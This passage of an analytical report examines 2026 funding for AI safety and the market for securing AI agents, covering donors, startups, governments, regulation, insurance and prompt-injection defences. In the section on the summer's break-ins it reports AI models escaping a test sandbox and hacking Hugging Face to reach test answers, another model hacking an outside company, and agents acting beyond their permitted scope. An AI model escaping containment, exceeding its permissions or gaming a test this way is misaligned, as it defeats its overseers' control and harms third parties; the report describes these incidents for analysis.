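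A grant to Epoch AI pays for data that anyone can use without contributing, which makes the data useful to governments and researchers but hard to sell. Not all grant money goes to research either. FAR.AI is using its funding to double its research team to more than 30 people, but also to run fellowships and hold three workshops a year.

The known amount of commercial money supporting work on catastrophic risk is small, but the total is uncertain. Goodfire and Gray Swan raised $190 million, about a fifth of the narrow total for 2026. That figure overstates funding for the research, because Goodfire's tools also help customers design models and Gray Swan sells guardrails. But it also leaves out companies such as Apollo Research, which publishes work on scheming but has no public figure for its investment. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture money in safety startups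 up to June 2026. If that includes Goodfire's and Gray Swan's rounds in 2025 and 2026, those two companies account for about nine tenths of it.

One reading of these numbers is that commercial funding far exceeds philanthropic funding and could ease the demands on donors. Investors put $150 million into Goodfire in February, close to the $160 million that Coefficient committed to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, in its largest AI safety grant. Interpretability research might otherwise have needed a grant of that size. Investors also bring their own staff to choose projects, and donors are short of such people. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field is about to receive billions but lacks the people and systems to spend them well, especially on small projects. In its first round, the platform had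 581 applications to review and gave a total of $1 million to 33 projects, while Neo raised a hundred times that amount from investors in July.

The other reading is that the two kinds of money buy different things, so the combined total misleads. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. No company would pay to have its own work slowed down. Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems, which has no obvious customer. Coefficient Giving's call for new founders, *Project Tailwind*, is aimed at "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls guardrails for AI a natural role for philanthropy because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate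 themselves. He has an interest in saying so, but his point about companies is hard to dispute. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate after OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a firm that depended on OpenAI for its revenue would have had a reason to go easy on the company.

The second reading describes most of the money better. The largest venture rounds went to companies that stop a business's agents from leaking data or exceeding their permissions, which few donors would have funded. The first reading is right about testing and interpretability, where companies and non-profits already do similar work. OpenAI chose two companies and two non-profits for the assessments on its premises. If customers paid for more of that testing, donors could move some of their money to policy and basic research, though they would still need staff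 to choose the grants.

### Funds that mix giving and investing

Some funders invest in companies because they care about safety. One is Juniper Ventures, the firm behind the $276 billion forecast. Its second fund received $2.5 million from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The fund's first three investments were Apollo; Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for sensitive data. Of the three, only Apollo clearly works on catastrophic risk. DNV's contribution equals only about half of one percent of 2025's grants.

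Halcyon Futures, an incubator, both gives new non-profits up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. It reports that the organisations it helped to start have since raised $500 million. Macroscopic invests for profit too, and BlueDot can make grants to companies in some cases. Apollo received a grant from the Berlin-based Global Technology Risk Foundation before Juniper invested in it.

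When Coefficient invests in an AI or biosecurity company, by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund says the purpose is to stop Coefficient from profiting when the policies it funds help a company it has backed. Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027.

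Such deals could count as both commercial funding and philanthropic spending. If Coefficient put $20 million into a safety startup, the startup would announce a $20 million round, and Coefficient might include the same $20 million in its AI safety spending. The malaria charity would later record the value of the shares, which could be zero. If such deals totaled hundreds of millions of dollars, they would greatly change the narrow total but barely affect the wide one.

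### Governments and AI laboratories

*A genealogy of AI safety* records $159 million in government money for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. It also records $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from America's National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. These five amounts total about $309 million, but they are cumulative, so they can't be compared with one year's grants. In October 2026 the British Treasury announced £120 million (about $160 million) for the AI Security Institute, roughly as much as the dataset had recorded for it until then.

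Governments are clearly a large source of funds for the field, but the evidence doesn't show that they give more than donors. The dataset's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is contradicted by Coefficient's own figures. The dataset's funding chart includes about $335 million of itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone committed in 2025. The chart leaves out donors' overall totals to avoid double counting, and government awards dominate what remains.

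Some funds also combine public and private money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, has more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so counting the whole amount as government spending would overstate what taxpayers paid. The project doesn't publish each backer's share.

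The AI laboratories' own safety research may be larger than any of these, but they don't publish what it costs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research on safety and interpretability in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. It would be hard to say how much of that budget was for safety, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

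A hypothetical laboratory that employed 200 safety researchers, at $1 million each per year in pay and computing, would spend $200 million a year. That is more than a third of all philanthropic commitments in 2025, so three such laboratories would exceed the total. Computing could easily push real spending higher. Companies' pledges are a poor guide to what they actually spend. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team the following May.

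Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to find, though much of it isn't cash. Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation, but the computing may cost the company less to supply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's training service. Mercor, which supplies training data, has set aside $5 million for safety research, including time with its experts. Credits can't cover a researcher's living expenses, so adding them to cash grants at face value overstates the total.

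### Donations that depend on AI share prices

The grants could soon grow much faster. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund if shareholders approve. It also matches employees' gifts of shares at up to three to one.

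None of this money is reserved for AI safety. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable", according to the headline of Canelakes (2026). Anthropic's example of a possible use for its fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may prefer to support global health or animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also hard to turn into grants. It holds $167 billion of assets, according to *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is only 0.15% of those assets.

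Still, a small fraction of such sums would change the comparison. If Anthropic's founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all donors committed in 2025. If Anthropic's shares lost 80% of their value, the field would receive $112 million a year at the same rates of giving.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes from this that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Existing donors' wealth may depend on it too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted saw at least a 10% chance that the leading laboratories' value or revenue would fall by 80% within two years. Such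 a fall would probably also deter investors from AI security startups, so donors might have less to give just when safety companies most needed another source of money.

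## What drives the growth, and what could slow it?

Companies' growing use of AI agents is the best-supported explanation for the growth in spending on securing AI. Vendors constantly cite security incidents, regulation and insurance in their sales material, but these have had a less visible effect on budgets.

### More agents, more permissions

AI agents can do more damage than chatbots because they can act on their mistakes, for example by issuing a refund that company policy doesn't allow. Each agent needs an account, permissions and a record of what it did, but companies have granted permissions faster than they have set up the records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action an agent takes. At least 21% must therefore allow unsupervised actions that they can't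 fully trace. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

Nearly all of 2026's largest funding rounds for securing AI went to companies that control agents. A study by IANS and Artico found that AI is now the leading driver of buyers' new security spending (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). The same study found that overall budgets were roughly flat (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*), so much of the money for AI has to come from other security spending.

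McKinsey expects security budgets to grow by about 2.5% a year for three years, while the share spent on tools for agents rises from about 4% to 15%. At those rates, a company that spends $100 on security today, including $4 on tools for agents, would spend $107.70 in three years, including $16.20 on tools for agents. Its spending on everything else would fall from $96 to $91.50, or almost 5%. Sales of agent security would quadruple, and the vendors who stand to lose money from the shift have a strong incentive to add agent features to their existing products.

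Worry about AI agents predicts spending much less reliably. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and automated attacks, surveyed 300 security leaders, and Security Magazine reports that 97% expected a material incident caused by an AI agent within a year. The leaders allocated an average of about 6% of their security budgets to this risk, and 10% did not track it separately.

### Did the summer's break-ins change budgets?

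In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards switched off, in a supposedly sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they believed the test answers were stored. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts this and several similar cases. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

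Investors soon cited the Hugging Face breach. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), an article from the venture firm a16z, opens with it before presenting a survey of security chiefs. Trent (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reports that 87% of the 100 respondents expected security spending to rise. But buyers gave similar answers before July. In December 2025, nearly 90% of RH-ISAC's respondents expected to invest more in AI-related security. *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* (Storm, Bartus and Wang) reported from a spring survey of 45 security leaders that securing AI was already the biggest reason their budgets were growing. BCG, which surveyed security chiefs in March, attributed the growth in their spending to AI and compliance.

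Gartner's forecast for securing AI barely changed between May and late August. Gartner may have finished the August forecast before the news broke, but in its announcement that month it attributes the growth to other factors, including attacks through the third-party and open-source software in AI projects.

Venture funding initially seems to be better evidence of an effect. We can divide the rounds counted earlier for companies that secure AI into those through the end of June and those after it.

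| Companies included | January to June 2026 | July to 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | $217 million ($36 million a month) | $400 million ($80 million a month) |
| The same, plus Goodfire, Braintrust and Gray Swan | $487 million ($81 million a month) | $400 million ($80 million a month) |

The monthly pace more than doubles in the first row but doesn't change in the second, which adds three companies that test or inspect models. Neo's and Zenity's rounds supplied $225 million of the $400 million, and Neo's investors had probably begun negotiating before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach. The funding data is therefore consistent with the breach having a large effect or none.

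One reason to expect a weak effect is that the usual product in this market, which controls a business's own agents, would not have helped Hugging Face or OpenAI much. Hugging Face was attacked by somebody else's models, so it needed ordinary security, such as better protection for its passwords and keys. OpenAI needed a stronger test environment. The clearest commercial response was OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire.

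An effect may still appear in 2027 budgets, since many companies set them in the autumn. An incident that cost an ordinary company a lot of money would probably have a larger effect. CSIS notes that none of the summer's cases caused substantial real-world harm.

### Regulation, and what happened when deadlines moved

Laws give companies a reason to buy governance software even if nothing has gone wrong. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that AI regulation would extend to 75% of the world's economies by 2030, and based its forecast of governance spending mainly on this. In May, Colorado repealed its AI law, and in July the EU postponed the most demanding part of its own.

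The EU made the change through the AI Omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to apply six days later. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

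| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including many transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

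The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so buyers can learn from the standards what evidence they will need. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Until the others appear, a company that buys governance software is partly guessing what it will have to prove.

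Colorado replaced its AI law instead of only postponing it. The original required impact assessments and risk-management programmes from June 2026, which together cover most of what governance platforms do. The replacement, signed on 14 May, drops both requirements, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and requires documentation, transparency and certain consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Some demand may survive, because Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), though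 using a framework doesn't oblige them to buy software.

Gartner's August figure for governance spending is lower than its February figure, but it probably covers less, so the drop isn't evidence that these changes cut demand. In the August forecast, spending on governance platforms grows by 68.0% in 2027, almost the same as the whole market's 68.7%, even though companies now have until that December to prepare for the main European rules. Either compliance dates matter little to these buyers or Gartner hadn't yet allowed for the later deadline.

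Regulation can't explain much of the market's growth through sales of governance platforms, which account for $120 million of the $1,286 million in growth that Gartner's figures show for 2026, or about 9%. The law also drives some spending on testing, particularly at AI laboratories, whose duties under the EU Act already apply.

### Insurance and customers' contracts

Insurers could push companies to buy AI safety products, as fire insurers pushed builders to fit sprinklers, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid covering AI risks.

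Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover losses that insurers never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are nervous because one badly calibrated AI inspection system can pass an entire run of faulty products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one.

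*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that insurers had 2,369 AI exclusions on record in 49 states by mid-2026. That overstates how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of requests.

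Specialist policies are starting to fill the gap, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. From January 2027, Cowbell will cover American businesses for losses when an agent exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A customer would struggle to prove such a claim without a record of what the agent was allowed to do, so policies like this could create demand for identity and logging tools.

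Sellers present the link between AI security and insurance cover as already established. Adversa AI, a red-teaming company, tells customers that only those who test their controls and keep the evidence will get cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues more cautiously by analogy with cybersecurity, where insurers send applicants long questionnaires and charge less to those with good safeguards. The insurer Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance, but an insurance practitioner quoted by Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion for getting cover.

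The history of cyber insurance is also less encouraging than the article suggests. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Cyber insurance prices fell for a fourth year in 2026 because supply exceeded demand, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*. Insurers competing for customers in this market will hesitate to make them buy a guardrail first. A discount would have to be large to persuade a company to buy one. A company that pays $200,000 for its policy would need 25% off to cover a $50,000 guardrail subscription from Plover.

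If insurers did start to require controls, they would probably need new ones. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them. Her business benefits from that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute in some cases. A login check, for example, can verify who is using a system but not whether a legal citation in the answer is real.

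Large customers may have more leverage than insurers. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, reports in *Covering AI* that large customers now write such insurance into contracts with suppliers, often with limits above $10 million per claim. Customers can also ask about AI in the security questionnaires they send to suppliers, but a small supplier can often answer with a written policy that costs it nothing. Insurance premiums don't count as spending on securing AI either. Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)), so analysts will have to divide its revenue between the AI security and insurance markets.

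Insurance exclusions could also shrink the market. CSIS argues that companies will use less AI if they can't insure it, and companies that cancel agent projects don't need to buy security for them.

### Protection that nobody pays for separately

If 30 of Plover's 80 customers cancel because a Microsoft package they already pay for includes a similar guardrail, Plover loses $1.5 million a year. Microsoft's revenue doesn't change and all 80 companies are still protected, so measured spending on guardrails falls even though just as many companies use them.

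Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which made up 36% of spending in its four named segments in 2026. In the other two segments, it expects larger companies to buy the startups that are entering. The purchases by F5, CrowdStrike and others fit that forecast. ETR found that large increases in security spending were becoming less common, which also favors large vendors because a feature in an existing contract needs no new approval.

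Sellers of separate tools can fairly reply that a business may use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as AI features inside its personnel and accounting software, and wants one set of rules and one log for all of them. Gartner makes this argument for governance platforms, and adds that ordinary security tools often treat AI applications like any other software. A laboratory that checks its own model also has a conflict of interest, because every reported failure makes its main product look worse.

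The argument that buyers need an independent product is stronger against the laboratories and cloud providers than against large security companies. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco don't make the leading models, and they can also check several models at once, so a startup can be right about the need for independence and still lose the sale to a much larger independent vendor. Gartner warns that consolidation can also hurt buyers by stifling innovation and leaving them with products that no longer meet their needs.

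### Defences that don't work well enough

Prompt injection is hard to stop because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. The words "forward this thread to the following address" in an email may be a quotation, a legitimate request or an attack, and a filter cannot reliably distinguish them.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than attacks. If a bank's assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block about 1,000 legitimate requests to catch at most 10 attacks. Many companies in that position would have the filter log suspicious requests without blocking them. According to CyberMaterial, a newsletter summarising an industry podcast, vendors at the 2026 RSA security conference said their customers mostly used the tools this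 way, and none had successful blocking at scale. The account is second-hand, but it fits BCG's finding that few companies had prompt injection detection in full use.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A vendor can truthfully advertise the 99% figure, but most buyers can't test what it means for them. Frontier Economics found the same problem in Britain's assurance market. This could slow sales if disappointed customers don't renew, or raise them for a while if they buy a second filter. Gartner expects adoption to speed up once the defences become more reliable, which implies that their current weakness is holding some buyers back.

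The laboratories could also solve part of the problem by training models to ignore instructions hidden in documents. That would hurt companies that sell little besides injection filters. It would matter less to companies that manage agents' permissions, because an agent that resists injection is still dangerous if it has access to the wrong database. Gartner doesn't appear to expect a quick solution, since it predicts that weak access controls and prompt injection will account for more than half of successful attacks on AI agents by 2029.

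### The cloud security comparison

Investors who expect this market to become large often have cloud security in mind. When companies moved their software from their own servers to rented ones, they needed tools to find mistakes such as a customer database left open to the internet. These tools are now sold together as cloud-native application protection platforms. According to Dell'Oro's figures in ISE Magazine, sales reached nearly $4 billion in 2025 after growing by more than 60% a year for five years, which puts the 2020 market at no more than:

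4 / 1.6^5 ≈ $0.38 billion

Gartner's forecast for securing AI has almost the same growth rate, 60% a year, rising from an implied $1.55 billion in 2025 to $16.4 billion in 2030. The cloud figures show that a security category can grow that fast for five years, which makes the forecast more plausible. But securing AI would start from a base four times as large, so it would have to add about $15 billion in yearly sales, compared with the $3.6 billion that cloud protection added. Dell'Oro's own forecast of nearly $8 billion for AI systems security in 2030 would still be twice cloud protection's 2025 sales.

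The comparison also gives some support to both sides of the argument about bundling. Wiz, which led the cloud category in 2025, began as a startup and sold a product that worked across several providers' clouds, even though those providers offered their own security tools. AI security startups hope to repeat that success. But the next three companies were Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Google now owns Wiz.

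The technical problems in cloud security and AI security differ more than one would expect from the sales figures. A database is either open to the internet or it isn't, so a cloud security tool can check the setting, show the customer the mistake and confirm the repair. No comparable check can confirm that an agent will never follow a malicious instruction. The comparison works better for inventories of agents and their permissions, which also work by reading settings, than for filters that judge language.

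Some of the growth in either category could come from new names for old products. If a data-protection company with $40 million of sales starts calling its software AI security, the AI security market grows by $40 million, but the company's customers spend nothing extra. An analyst who tracks both markets should see data protection shrink by the same amount. Growth percentages can also be high because a market started small, even though the added sales are real. A small base can't explain Gartner's forecast alone, because the dollars added each year rise from $1.3 billion in 2026 to $2.9 billion in 2028. Relabelling is harder to rule out, since almost half of the 2026 increase comes from the undefined "other securing AI" segment.
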